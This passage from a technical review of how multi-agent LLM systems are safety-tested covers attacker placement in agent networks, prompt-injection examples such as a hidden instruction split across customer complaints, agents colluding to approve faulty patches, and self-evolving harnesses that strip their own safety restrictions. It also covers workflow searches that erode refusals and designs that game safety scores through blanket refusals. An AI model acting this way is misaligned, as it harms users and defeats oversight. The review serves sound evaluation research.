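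It's less obvious why this graph did worse than the complete graph in *NetSafe*, since the attacker reaches everyone directly in both. A likely reason is that each normal agent hears fewer honest agents. An agent on the ring hears two honest neighbours besides the attacker at the hub, compared with four honest agents in the complete graph. In the chain, the attacker sat at one end, so four of the five normal agents never heard from it directly. Final accuracy on the factual statements was 66.80% for the hub and ring, 80.39% for the complete graph and 84.18% for the chain. Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it accounts less well for the order of the graphs in between.

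Distance from the attacker is a related explanation. Liu and colleagues cite *NetSafe* for the finding that greater distance is associated with greater safety, but their own experiment is stronger evidence because they varied distance within each graph. *NetSafe*'s main comparison put the attacker at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star, so its position changed along with the graph. When Yu and colleagues moved the attacker on the commonsense questions, final accuracy changed by about two points at most. Accuracy in the chain even rose, from 65.35% to 67.50%, when the attacker moved from the end to the second position, where it is closer to the others on average.

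Distance probably matters more for private data than for a false claim. A birth date can cross only one link per round, and every agent on the way has to repeat it. But an agent that believes a false claim it receives starts to argue for it and becomes a new source of the claim.

In the fourth study, no agent was trying to corrupt the others, and the main danger was that no agent would recognise a harmful request. Here the chain can be the worst arrangement. These are the results for GPT-4o with private memory, where the star, chain and mesh each use four specialist agents:

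| Arrangement | Browser, harmful tasks completed | Browser, ordinary tasks completed | Code, harmful tasks completed | Code, ordinary tasks completed | Desktop, harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% | 13.6% |

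In the coding chain, work passed from a designer to a coder, a reviewer and a tester. The system refused 8.1% of harmful requests at the planning stage, compared with 84.4% for a single agent. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* suggests that this order resembles normal engineering, so a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents. In the browser star, the orchestrator sent each specialist a small instruction, such as a click, without its purpose. Mesh agents saw the whole goal and refused 78% of harmful browser requests at the planning stage.

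More connections can therefore make a network less safe when the danger comes from a lying member, because more agents are exposed to the liar, but safer when the danger comes from the request, because more agents can see what the work is for.

### Roles, memory, models and scoring

Even within one study, the graph is only one of the factors that determine the harm rate. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* reports in its abstract that attack success varies by up to 3.8 times. That figure compares a single browser agent, which completed 10% of harmful tasks, with an orchestrator and two specialists, which completed 38%. With one general-purpose executor in place of the specialists, the rate was between 3% and 5%. The paper classes all of these multi-agent versions as stars, but their harm rates range from 3% to 38% depending on how the developer divides the tools and instructions.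 That range is wider than the one between the star, chain and mesh on browser tasks.

Which network is safer can depend on whether agents share memory. On coding tasks with private memory, the star completed fewer harmful tasks than the mesh (17.5% versus 20.6%). When all agents could read the full history, the star's rate rose to 23.8% and the mesh's fell to 15.0%.

The definition of harm can also change which setup ranks as safest. On desktop tasks, the single agent has the lowest rate of completed harm, but it took harmful actions without finishing in another 18.2% of tasks. If any harmful action counts, the single agent and the chain tie for the highest rate at 22.7%, and the star has the lowest at 15.9%. These percentages come from 44 tasks, and the gap between the star and the chain in completed harm is three tasks.

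The model matters at least as much as the graph. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the coding tasks, so there was little harm for the graph to affect. Zhu and colleagues reported the opposite extreme in *MASTER*, where 99.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs were harmful by the last round and the choice of graph made little difference. Under the same attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended at 28.2% and Llama 3 70B, whose results depended most on the graph, ended at 79.0%.

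In *NetSafe*, the highest- and lowest-ranked graphs stayed the same when the model changed, but their accuracy differed. With Claude 3 Haiku, final accuracy on the factual statements was 28.57% in the chain and 9.43% in the hub and ring, far below the GPT-4o-mini results. The reassuring finding about stereotypes also didn't hold with Llama 3.1 70B, where accuracy fell from about 96% to about 70% in each of the three graphs that Yu and colleagues tried.

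The ranking of the graphs can also change with the number of attackers. With one attacker, the complete graph did best on maths, at 85.84%. With two, it fell to 73.45%, behind the chain at 82.74% and the cycle at 79.65%. The ranking with one attacker may have been mostly chance, because the five graphs finished within three points of one another and Yu and colleagues report variances of around 10<sup>−3</sup> between runs. That is a standard deviation of about three points if they measured accuracy from 0 to 1.

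In *MASTER*, the tasks changed along with the graph, because a language model read a description of each system and picked the graph that seemed to suit it. Data management systems were the easiest to attack and education systems the hardest. If the model tended to pick the hierarchy for data management, the hierarchy would look dangerous even if its links did no harm. The same selection error makes a generator's logs misleading.

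The attack in *MASTER* also always enters at the same agent, which in the hierarchy is the one linked to all the others. Other agents stay silent until a message reaches them. No model's harm rate exceeds 20% in the first round, as expected if only one of the five agents has spoken. Early differences between graphs may therefore reflect how many agents the attack has reached more than how well they resist it.

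### Isolating the effect of interaction

These problems are common. Yang and colleagues found that 42 of the 44 security evaluations they audited fixed the system's membership. The other two let agents create new agents, but only to a limited extent and under a single administrator. Of the 44, 38 report the communication topology but only 18 give an exact number of agents, so for most of them a developer couldn't tell whether the tested network was the same size as a newly generated one. Thirteen calculate their own attack success rates, using different units and definitions of success.

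Yang and colleagues are most concerned with what causes the harm. A network can fail a test for reasons that have nothing to do with its being a network, for instance because each of its agents would have failed alone. They propose to check this by removing the relation between agents and running the same attack again. Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be the harm rate with the relation in place and *r*<sub>0</sub> the rate without it. Their labels then correspond roughly to these cases:

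- *r*<sub>1</sub> ≈ *r*<sub>0</sub>: the network *inherited* the failure from its members.
- *r*<sub>1</sub> > *r*<sub>0</sub> > 0: interaction *amplified* it.
- *r*<sub>1</sub> > *r*<sub>0</sub> = 0: *composition* created it.

Suppose a customer's complaint to the online shop contains a hidden instruction to issue free discount codes. The planner reads the complaint and passes a summary to the coder, who issues the codes. The tester then gives the same complaint to a single agent with the same tools. If that agent issues the codes just as often, the network has inherited the weakness, and redesigning the graph won't fix it. Now suppose an attacker splits the instruction between two complaints, each harmless alone, and a different agent reads each one. If the codes are issued only when these agents can share what they read, the failure comes from composition, and the tester can prevent it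 by cutting the link between them.

Some failures require more than one agent. If two agents agree to approve each other's faulty patches, removing one of them also removes the collusion the tester wants to study. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the system intact and changing the relation between agents instead, for example by masking a channel.

Few evaluations make either comparison. Yang and colleagues count 21 evaluations of failures that have a single-agent counterpart, and six of these run the single agent. Of the 36 evaluations of failures without a counterpart, 12 vary the relation in question. The rest show that an attack works on a network, but not whether the network contributed to its success.

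*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* also tests a single agent, and reports 10% for it against 31% for the browser star. The difference may not all be amplification, because moving from one agent to a star also changed which agents held which tools and what each agent knew about the goal. The comparison between the star and the mesh is also confounded, because the mesh agents saw the whole request and the star's specialists did not. A developer who added links between those specialists without also telling them the goal couldn't count on getting the mesh's 7%.

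Relation removal gets harder when the system forms its own graph. If the tester deletes the link between the planner and the coder but leaves the generator running, the system may send the same summary through the reviewer. The harm rate would then stay the same, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the link was harmless. To learn what the link does, the tester has to freeze the rest of the graph. Leaving the generator running tests whether banning the link would help in practice.

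### What carries over to a self-forming system

Of the results from fixed networks, the mechanisms carry over best to networks that agents form themselves, because they don't depend on who designed the network. An agent is more likely to accept a false claim when most of the messages it receives support it, and a specialist that sees only a fragment of a harmful task has less reason to refuse. A developer can look for the same conditions in the logs of a system whose agents choose their own connections, for instance by counting how often an agent with access to the customer database acts on an instruction without seeing the original ticket. This would measure how often the conditions arise, but not how much harm results from them.

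The measured harm rates carry over more narrowly. Each one estimates *r*, the harm probability for a given graph and task in the deployment-risk formula, but only for the model, roles, memory and attack in that experiment. The rates also come only from runs that contained an attack. In the coding chain, 42.5% of harmful requests led to completed harm. If one ticket in a thousand is a harmful request, such requests would lead to completed harm in about 0.04% of all tickets. These studies don't estimate how often attacks occur.

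A formula that predicted *r* for untested graphs would be useful. Yu and colleagues compared several measures of graph structure with their accuracy results and concluded that such measures predict safety poorly, but one measure, the attacker's centrality, did better than they suggest. Its rank correlation with final accuracy was −0.90 on both the factual and the commonsense questions, so a more central attacker almost always meant lower accuracy. A strong negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a positive one, though they treat the negative sign as a mismatch between the rankings. On maths, where accuracy hardly differed between graphs, the correlation was 0.10. Five graphs are too few to establish a rule, and to apply one, a developer would have to know which agent the attacker will control.

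Network size also limits how far these results carry, especially to systems that recruit new agents, because the main comparisons in these studies use about half a dozen agents at most. In *NetSafe*, adding honest agents to outvote a liar helped only up to a point. With one attacker and the factual statements, accuracy in the hub and ring fell from 74.88% to 71.1% as the number of normal agents grew from seven to nine.

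Rankings and averages carry over worst. Suppose half of a system's harmful requests concern browsing and half concern code, and its harm rates are those in the table above. It would complete about 14% of the harmful requests if it always formed a mesh, 24% if it always formed a star, and 29% if it always formed a chain. If it formed a mesh for browsing and a star for code, it would complete about 12%, less than with any single graph. If it formed a star for browsing and a chain for code, it would complete about 37%, more than with any single graph. The average over all six combinations is 22%, which is not the rate for any of these systems.

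A generator might well choose the 37% combination. Of the three multi-agent graphs, the star completed more ordinary browser tasks than the other two, and the chain completed more ordinary coding tasks, though each beat the runner-up by only one task. A search that rewarded only ordinary success would therefore pick the most dangerous graph in both settings. With shared memory, the mesh completed more ordinary tasks and fewer harmful ones than the star in both settings, so the same search would pick the safer of those two graphs. Whether optimising for performance leads a generator to more dangerous graphs therefore depends on details outside the graph, such as shared memory.

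### The case for fixing the graph

Forced-graph tests are still worth running because holding everything else fixed and changing one link is the most direct way to find out what that link does. In a free-running system, the graph changes with the ticket, the roles and often the model, so a tester who sees more harm in dense graphs can't tell which of these is responsible. *MASTER* shows how quickly this problem appears once a model picks the graph for each case.

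Existing experiments often changed other things along with the graph, and they chose their graphs from a textbook list of chains, stars and trees. A developer can do better by drawing graphs from the generator's own logs, together with the tickets that produced them. The developer can then freeze each graph and compare it with a copy that lacks one relation, using the same attack and model. Yang and colleagues ask for future benchmarks to include paired tests of this kind, which change one factor and keep the definition of harm the same. If the developer samples graphs in proportion to how often the generator forms them, the results also show which relations cause the most harm in actual use.

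## Tests of workflows found by automated search

If an algorithm finds a workflow before deployment, a tester can treat it like one that a person designed, but only until the developer runs the search again. The developer will probably do so when the model or the workload changes, and the new search may find a quite different workflow.

### How AFlow searches

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) represents a workflow as a set of calls to a language model, joined by ordinary program code that can express sequences, loops and conditions. The search changes only the prompts and the code, and keeps the model, the output format and the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's output is, fixed. It can also insert ready-made blocks called operators, such as Ensemble, which takes several candidate answers and picks one.

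The developer supplies tasks and a function that scores the answers. AFlow sets aside 80% of the tasks for a final test and searches with the rest. It runs a blank workflow five times on the search tasks, keeps those whose scores vary most, and then repeats four steps:

1. It selects an earlier workflow to build on.
2. A language model reads that workflow, the record of earlier changes to it and logs of its answers, and proposes one change.
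3. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the search tasks and averages the scores.
4. It records the score, the change and whether the change helped, so that later proposals can build on successes and avoid known failures.

The selection in step 1 is partly random. If there are *n* candidates and workflow *i* has score *s<sub>i</sub>*, AFlow selects it with probability

*P*(*i*) = *λ*/*n* + (1 − *λ*) e<sup>*α*(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s*<sub>max</sub>)</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*α*(*s<sub>j</sub>* − *s*<sub>max</sub>)</sup>

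Here *s*<sub>max</sub> is the best score so far, *λ* is 0.2 and *α* is 0.4. A fifth of the probability is spread evenly over the candidates, and the rest is weighted towards high scores. The candidates always include the starting workflow, so the search can return to it if changes to the best workflows don't improve the score. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the average score of the top workflows stops improving.

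In one search on school maths problems, AFlow added operators in rounds 2 and 3 and improved prompts in rounds 8 and 10. In round 5 it tried a reviewer that changed finished answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 87.0% when asked directly and 94.7% inside the workflow that AFlow found. But the search maximises only the task score, which includes neither harm nor cost. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues calculated cost in dollars only to compare finished workflows.

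### Refusals before and after a search

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how such a search affects safety. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from 2024, both to write answers and to run operators such as Ensemble. The search started from a single step that generates an answer and ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval. They then used RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code, to compare the original single step with the workflow that did best on the HumanEval test set. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10, with 0 counted as a refusal.

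The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Nobody had attacked the system or shown it a harmful request during the search. The final workflow also looked harmless, since it only generated three independent answers and used an ensemble step to choose one.

Shao and colleagues trace the damage to that ensemble step, which tended to pick the more detailed answer. In one case it picked a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message to simulate this. This preference is useful on HumanEval, because a more detailed answer is more likely to pass the tests and a refusal can never pass.

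The paper's example concerns a choice between two pieces of harmful code, but the loss of refusals appears to have mattered much more. Out of 160 requests, refusals fell from 58 before the search to 9 after it, and successful attacks rose from 87 to 133. Among the requests that the system did not refuse, the attack success rate rose only from 85% (87 of 102) to 88% (133 of 151).

A rough calculation, which Shao and colleagues don't make, shows that three tries could account for nearly the whole fall in refusals. If any answer beats a refusal, the workflow refuses only when all three tries do. If the tries are independent, this happens with probability

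0.363<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.048

or 4.8%, close to the observed 5.6%. On 160 requests, that is a difference of about one refusal.

The calculation assumes that each try refuses as often as the original single step did, which would be false if the search had also rewritten the prompt in a way that discouraged refusals. It assumes that the ensemble step never picks a refusal when an answer is available. It also assumes that the tries are independent and that every request is equally likely to be refused, which is doubtful. Shao and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.1, where it gives much the same response each time. If the model refused 30% of the requests every time and each of the others 9% of the time, the average would still be 36.3%, but three tries would lower it only to about 30%.

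Any such variation between requests raises the result above 4.8%, so the observed rate is close to the lowest that three tries alone could produce. Either the model's responses varied more than expected at that temperature, or something else in the new workflow also reduced refusals. A tester could find out which by running one of the three generation steps alone on the same requests.

Under the same assumptions, the refusal rate depends heavily on how the workflow chooses between its three answers. If it refused whenever at least two tries refused, the rate would be about 30%. If it refused whenever any try did, the rate would be

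1 − (1 − 0.363)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.74

All three rules use the same graph, so a safety check limited to the nodes and edges would not detect the difference. The strictest rule would also cause many more refusals of harmless requests. Shao and colleagues tried a milder fix by adding an instruction to the ensemble step to pay attention to safety. Refusals rose to 13.1% and attack success fell to 77.5%, which is still far worse than the single step.

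These results come from one search, so they show that optimising for performance can make a workflow much less safe, but not how often this happens. But other searches could easily find the same structure. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues report that AFlow built ensemble-like workflows for maths problems even without the Ensemble operator.

The age of the model matters too. Shao and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Coder-480B, a newer model, which refused 99.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests. Three independent tries would lower that only to 98.2%, so an ensemble should do little damage to a model that nearly always refuses. But a high starting rate doesn't protect against every kind of self-modification. When they gave the same model strategies and memories it had built up from earlier programming work, its refusal rate fell to 54.4%.

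Nobody seems to have repeated the AFlow test with the models of 2026.

### Safety as a search objective

If the damage comes from a score that doesn't measure harm, the obvious remedy is to make safety an objective of the search. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) does this with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of designs and breeds new ones from the best. The population starts with seven hand-written designs, including a debate between agents and a single agent that reasons step by step. In each generation, the algorithm measures every new design's capability and safety and groups designs with similar code. Within each group, it keeps the *Pareto front*, the designs that no other design beats on one objective without doing worse on the other.

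The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) then writes the next ten designs, each by modifying one surviving design or combining two. Similar designs are grouped and compete only within their group, which keeps unusual designs in the search long enough to improve.

In the mode that seeks safe designs, Rosser and Foerster ran three searches of 20 generations, each with a different capability benchmark: DROP for reading comprehension, MMLU for general knowledge or GPQA for hard science questions. All three used SaladData, a set of harmful requests, to measure safety. A language model judged the answers against yes/no questions drawn from the principles that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. They also measured helpfulness on TruthfulQA questions to check that each design was still useful.

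They report an average safety gain of 79.4%. This is relative to the safest of the seven starting designs, which scored 40.8. The three selected designs scored 73.2 on average, a rise of 32.4 points, but the results were uneven:

| Capability benchmark | Capability, best starting design | Capability, selected design | Safety, selected design | Helpfulness, selected design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
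| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Adding safety as an objective more than doubled safety in two searches and raised it by about a fifth in the third. The DROP design scored 16 points below the best starting design on capability, although Rosser and Foerster say that the designs maintained or improved capability. The MMLU design scored about ten points lower on helpfulness than the starting designs, which all scored between 85 and 88. Only the GPQA design became safer without losing capability or helpfulness, and its safety gain was the smallest.

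The GPQA search also produced a design that scored 95.2 on safety and only 49.6 on helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster found that some designs raised their safety scores by giving a stock refusal to any question outside their domain, and they excluded such designs when choosing the best one. A developer who measured only capability on one benchmark and safety on another could have deployed such a design, because a system can score well on both while refusing most other work.

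AgentBreeder also has an adversarial mode, which rewards both capability and unsafe answers. Rosser and Foerster report that this search produced designs vulnerable to attack while also improving capability. A good score on ordinary tasks is therefore no evidence that a workflow is safe. However, the search aimed for unsafe designs, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a search for capability alone would find them.

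Performance and safety don't always conflict. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) searched over an agent's *harness*, meaning everything around the model, including its prompts, tools, checks and orchestration. Each task asked for code that had to pass ordinary tests and withstand a known exploit. When the search optimised only for passing the ordinary tests, security improved slightly. This result probably differs from the AFlow result because it involves a different kind of safety. A user who asks for a login page wants it to work and to be secure, and a more careful programmer is better at both. The safe response to a request for malware is to leave the task undone, which a search for completed tasks will not reward.

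After a search with two objectives, someone still has to choose one design to deploy. Rosser and Foerster picked the design with the highest sum of capability and safety, while Yu, Miculicich and colleagues picked the one whose weaker score was highest. These rules can lead to different choices. A workflow with 95% capability and 40% safety has a higher sum than one with 65% on both, but its weaker score is lower. A developer could instead set a minimum level of safety and maximise performance among the designs that meet it. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues object that this doesn't map out the trade-off between safety and performance, but that may not matter to a developer who already knows how much harm is unacceptable.

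Separate averages can also hide failures. If a workflow's code works on 80% of tasks and is secure on 80%, it may meet both standards on anywhere from 60% to 80% of them, depending on how much the failures overlap. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues therefore report how often a single run meets both.

Some safeguards are better kept out of the search. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent that edits its own harness may remove the harness's safety restrictions. It recommends placing safeguards where the agent can't change them and reviewing the evolved code before use. That review would catch a deleted permission check, but it probably wouldn't have caught the AFlow ensemble, which contained nothing suspicious.

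### Testing the search as well as the result

A developer who plans to deploy one searched workflow should test that workflow. A claim about the search method needs more than one search, because a different random seed can lead to a different workflow. More harmful requests won't make up for this. Suppose that the true attack success rate varies between searches with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points around an average of 50%. A tester who runs 160 requests on one workflow estimates that average with a standard error of

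√(15<sup>2</sup> + 50<sup>2</sup>/160) ≈ 15.5 points

If the tester instead runs 16 requests on each of ten workflows from separate searches, the standard error is

√(15<sup>2</sup>/10 + 50<sup>2</sup>/160) ≈ 6.2 points

Both tests use the same number of requests, but the second covers ten searches. The extra searches cost money, and even ten are too few to rule out an occasional unsafe workflow. If all ten produce safe workflows, the 95% upper bound on the share of searches that produce an unsafe one is still about 26%.

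Repeated searches are already normal practice in some performance research. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) analyses 24 searches, with three seeds for each combination of four benchmarks and two search frameworks. It uses 300 tasks from each benchmark for the search, 150 for separate audits and about 300 for the final test. Safety researchers could copy this design. Shao and colleagues compared only the start and end of the search, so future studies could also test the intermediate workflows to show whether refusals decline gradually or collapse when one particular operator appears.

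Separate test data matter because a search selects the designs that score highest, and some of them score well by chance. AgentBreeder produces 200 new designs in 20 generations and scores the safety of each on 100 requests. If all 200 had the same true score of 40% and each were tested on a fresh sample of requests, the highest measured score would be about 53%. Rosser and Foerster avoided this error by reporting results on 250 held-out samples.

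However, fresh samples from the same benchmark weren't enough to expose the stock refusals. The design that scored 95.2 on safety did so on held-out data, and its low helpfulness score revealed the problem. A tester should therefore hold out whole kinds of test as well as individual requests. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding safety tests to the benchmark set, so that each new agent has to pass them before it designs the next. This is in some tension with holding tests out, because a test that influences which designs are kept is no longer independent evidence about those designs. Such checks are still worth having, but a developer needs one set of safety tests for the search and a different one for the release decision.

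The tests also have to be run again after every new search, and sometimes even when there has been no new search. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to make programs cheaper to run while still checking permissions correctly. One way to save money is to store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the user's access token changes. A program that did this passed every test at first. Then the researchers introduced delegated permissions, which someone else could withdraw without changing the token, and the program went on acting on permissions that had been withdrawn.

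Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran 48 searches with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the searches kept using their old scores after the rules changed, 22 retained an unsafe program, all of them GPT-5.6 Sol's. Each of those 22 archives already held a correct program, but the old scores ranked it lower. After the researchers rescored the archives under the new rules, all 48 searches ended with programs that passed the updated tests, though three still performed unauthorised actions on separately written tests not used in the search. The programs were components of single agents, not networks, and the study doesn't replicate the AFlow experiment. But AFlow also selects workflows by stored scores, so a developer who resumes an old search should rescore its candidates first.

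Retesting protects users only if a failed test changes what runs. In another experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues started from programs that had already failed and asked a model for two replacements. In 14 cases, both replacements failed too. Such searches commonly keep the current version when no candidate passes, which would have left the unsafe program running in all 14 cases. Going back to the original, unoptimised program restored safety every time. This works only while the original still meets the current rules, so a developer should retest the original too and pause the system if it fails.

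## Tests of networks generated for each task

If a trained network generates a new communication graph for each task, developers can't safety-test the graphs for future tasks because those graphs don't exist yet. The tester has to examine the generator instead, including its inputs and what its training rewards. So far, developers of these generators have mostly tested whether the system still answers correctly after some of its agents start to misbehave.

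### How G-Designer turns a task into edges

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *G-Designer*, start from a fixed list of agents and train a network to choose the edges between them. The network is a *variational graph auto-encoder*. Its encoder compresses each agent into a short list of numbers with some randomness added, and its decoder turns these numbers into edges. It works in four steps:

1. A text-embedding model converts each agent's description (its language model, role and tools) into a vector of 384 numbers. It does the same with the task, which joins the graph as an extra node linked to every agent.
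2. The developer supplies a simple starting graph, which was a chain in the experiments. The encoder mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours and outputs a mean and a spread for each agent. It then draws a random vector *h<sub>i</sub>* for agent *i* from the normal distribution with that mean and spread.
3. For each ordered pair of agents, the decoder computes a score *w<sub>ij</sub>* from *h<sub>i</sub>*, *h<sub>j</sub>* and the task's vector. It draws a random number *ε* between 0 and 1 and calculates the strength of the edge:

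   *S<sub>ij</sub>* = sigmoid((log *ε* − log(1 − *ε*) + *w<sub>ij</sub>*)/*τ*)

4. A final step replaces this sketch with a simpler graph that stays close to both the sketch and the starting chain.

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because *τ* is only 0.01, the strength is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so step 3 is effectively a weighted coin toss. A score of 0 produces an edge half the time, and a score of 2 produces one about 88% of the time. When the task was to write a function that measures the length of a string, G-Designer kept two of its five agents: an algorithm designer and a programmer, which receives the designer's messages.

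Zhang, Yue and colleagues define the ideal graph *G* for a task *Q* as the one that minimises

−*u*(*G*(*Q*)) + *β*<sub>1</sub>‖*G*‖ + *β*<sub>2</sub>|*Ĝ*(*Q̂*) − *G*(*Q*)|

Here *u* is the quality of the answer, ‖*G*‖ is the resources needed to run the graph, and the last term is how much the output changes when an attacker alters the task and the system. The training loss omits this last term and rewards good answers, sparse graphs and closeness to the starting chain. Training runs the agents on sampled graphs for 40 or 80 tasks and makes the graphs that gave good answers more likely.

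Even if included, the omitted term would measure consistency rather than harm, so a system that leaked a customer's card number both with and without an attack would get a perfect score on it.

### How ARG-Designer adds agents one at a time

G-Designer can leave agents out but can't add a role that isn't on its list. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Assemble Your Crew*, built ARG-Designer to generate the agents and the edges together. Like the generator that Suwannapichat and colleagues built, it chooses one agent at a time, then that agent's incoming edges, until it produces a stop signal. The probability of a graph is the product of the probabilities of these decisions:

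*P*(*G* | *Q*) = ∏<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*v<sub>i</sub>* | *G*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>, *Q*) ∏<sub>*j*&lt;*i*</sub> *P*(*e<sub>ji</sub>* | *v<sub>i</sub>*, *G*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>, *Q*)

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the role of agent *i*, *e<sub>ji</sub>* is the decision whether agent *j* writes to it, and *G*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub> is the graph so far. Suppose that for the discount ticket the generator picks a coder first with probability 0.6, then a tester with probability 0.5, an edge from coder to tester with probability 0.9, and then the stop signal with probability 0.7. It forms this graph with probability

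0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.19

This is *p*(*G* | *x*) from the deployment-risk formula, so a tester with access to the generator can calculate how likely a worrying graph is for a given ticket without waiting for one to appear.

ARG-Designer picks a role by comparing its current state with a vector for each role's description, so a developer can add roles without retraining it. When Li and colleagues added a "Lawyer" to the pool and asked about a contract and an embargo, ARG-Designer put that role at the centre of the graph.

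To train ARG-Designer's graph generator, Li and colleagues first ran tasks on preset graphs, such as a star of six agents, and kept those that solved the task. They trained the generator to imitate these graphs, then trained it further on a mixture of small graphs, some of the original graphs, and copies of the originals from which they had removed agents or edges without making the answer wrong. Safety was not a criterion in either stage, so a graph that solved the task while exposing private data would still count as a good example. Pruning also tends to remove an agent that only checks for danger, because the answer is usually just as correct without it.

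*TopoDIM* (2026) extends step-by-step generation to three types of edge. An agent can read another's output, give feedback that the other must act on, or debate with it for two rounds. The training reward is

*R* = *λR*<sub>task</sub> + (1 − *λ*)*R*<sub>div</sub>

where *R*<sub>task</sub> is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and *R*<sub>div</sub> is higher when the graph mixes the types of edge more evenly. This may lead to more review than a reward for correct answers alone, but the bonus is the same whether or not the feedback catches anything harmful. After training, each agent receives a small network that imitates the central generator, so the agents can choose their own connections.

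### Redrawing the graph every round

These generators draw the graph before the agents start work, so they can't respond to what agents do during the run. *TodyComm* redraws the graph each round. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier rounds, reads each agent's last answer and those of its neighbours and gives the agent a score between 0 and 1. The system excludes agents that score well below the average from that round. It then ranks pairs of the remaining agents by the product of their scores and adds edges in that order, skipping any that would create a loop or exceed a limit on connections.

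Suppose the coder scores 0.9, the tester 0.8 and a database specialist 0.1, for an average of 0.6. A cutoff 0.2 below the average excludes the specialist, and the only edge runs from the coder to the tester. After the last round, the scores also determine how much each agent's answer counts in the final decision.

The training reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, with no separate term for safety. The network still learns to avoid adversarial agents without labels that identify them, because some agents turn adversarial during training and argue for wrong answers.

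*DyTopo* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses no training. In each round, a manager agent sets a goal, and every other agent writes a short description of what it needs and what it can offer. For example, a developer agent that has just finished a module might need test cases and offer code. An embedding model converts the descriptions into vectors. If the similarity between one agent's offer and another's need exceeds a threshold, the system creates an edge from the first to the second. Because there is no training objective, designers can address safety only through the prompts and the threshold. The descriptions give a readable reason for every edge, which is useful when investigating an incident.

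### The designers' own robustness tests

Four of these systems come with tests in which the researchers corrupted some of the agents:

| System | Agents corrupted | Who chose them | What the test scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Designer | 1 of 5, through its system prompt | The researchers, by an unstated rule | Accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) and school maths (GSM8K) | 84.5% to 84.2% on MMLU, 95.0% to 92.5% on GSM8K |
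| ARG-Designer | 1, through an injected prompt | The researchers, by an unstated rule | Task performance, on a benchmark that the text doesn't name | Loss of 2.15% |
| TopoDIM | 1 of 5, prompted to produce failures | Random selection | Programming problems solved (LiveCodeBench) | Loss of 0.3 points |
| TodyComm | 2, 3 or 4 of 6, turning bad in round 3 or 4 | The researchers, with the round left to chance | Accuracy on five sets of questions | 72.1%, 68.9% and 64.7% on MMLU |

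In the same test as TopoDIM, a fixed debate between agents lost 1.2 points, and three other methods that *TopoDIM* calls dynamic lost 0.43 points on average.

The smallest of these losses are too small to interpret. Later papers that follow G-Designer's setup use 153 MMLU questions, so a loss of 0.3 points is about half a question. One stripped-down version of G-Designer scored higher under attack than without an attack (82.0% against 81.3%), so a difference of less than a point may well be noise. GSM8K gives a better estimate because it has 1,319 questions, and the loss there was 2.5 points, or about 33 questions. TopoDIM's test used 360 problems, so the gap between TopoDIM and the fixed debate is about three problems.

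It's also unclear whether adapting the graph to the task caused the robustness. In G-Designer's test on MMLU, some simple fixed structures lost up to 11.0 points, and AutoGen lost 9.9. But GPTSwarm, which optimises a single graph in advance for all tasks, lost only 0.3, the same as G-Designer. Zhang, Yue and colleagues attribute this to the way GPTSwarm optimises its individual agents. *TopoDIM* includes GPTSwarm in its average for dynamic methods, so that average is a poor measure of what generating a graph for each task adds.

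Corrupting one agent also has different effects in different systems because their graphs differ in size. *PRISM* (Phuong, Li and Wang, 2026) reran ARG-Designer with a small model and found that its graphs had three agents on average. One corrupted agent is a third of such a group, compared with a fifth of a group of five. When G-Designer keeps only two agents out of five, an agent corrupted at random has a 60% chance of being left out. If it is left out, the attack fails because the graph is small, whether or not the generator detected the corruption.

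Zhang, Yue and colleagues suggest that the encoder detects malicious inputs during training and removes the corresponding edges. One result gives this some support. The loss on GSM8K grew from 2.5 to 5.4 points when they removed the component that encodes the agents' descriptions. An attack on an agent's system prompt can change the description that the encoder receives. But an agent that becomes malicious during a run, for instance after it reads a poisoned web page, keeps the same description, and G-Designer has already generated the graph by then.

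*TodyComm* tests something close to this. Its agents keep their roles and answer normally until the third or fourth of four rounds, then defend wrong answers with plausible reasoning. These are the accuracies on MMLU with GPT-4.1-nano:

| Method | 2 of 6 agents corrupted | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
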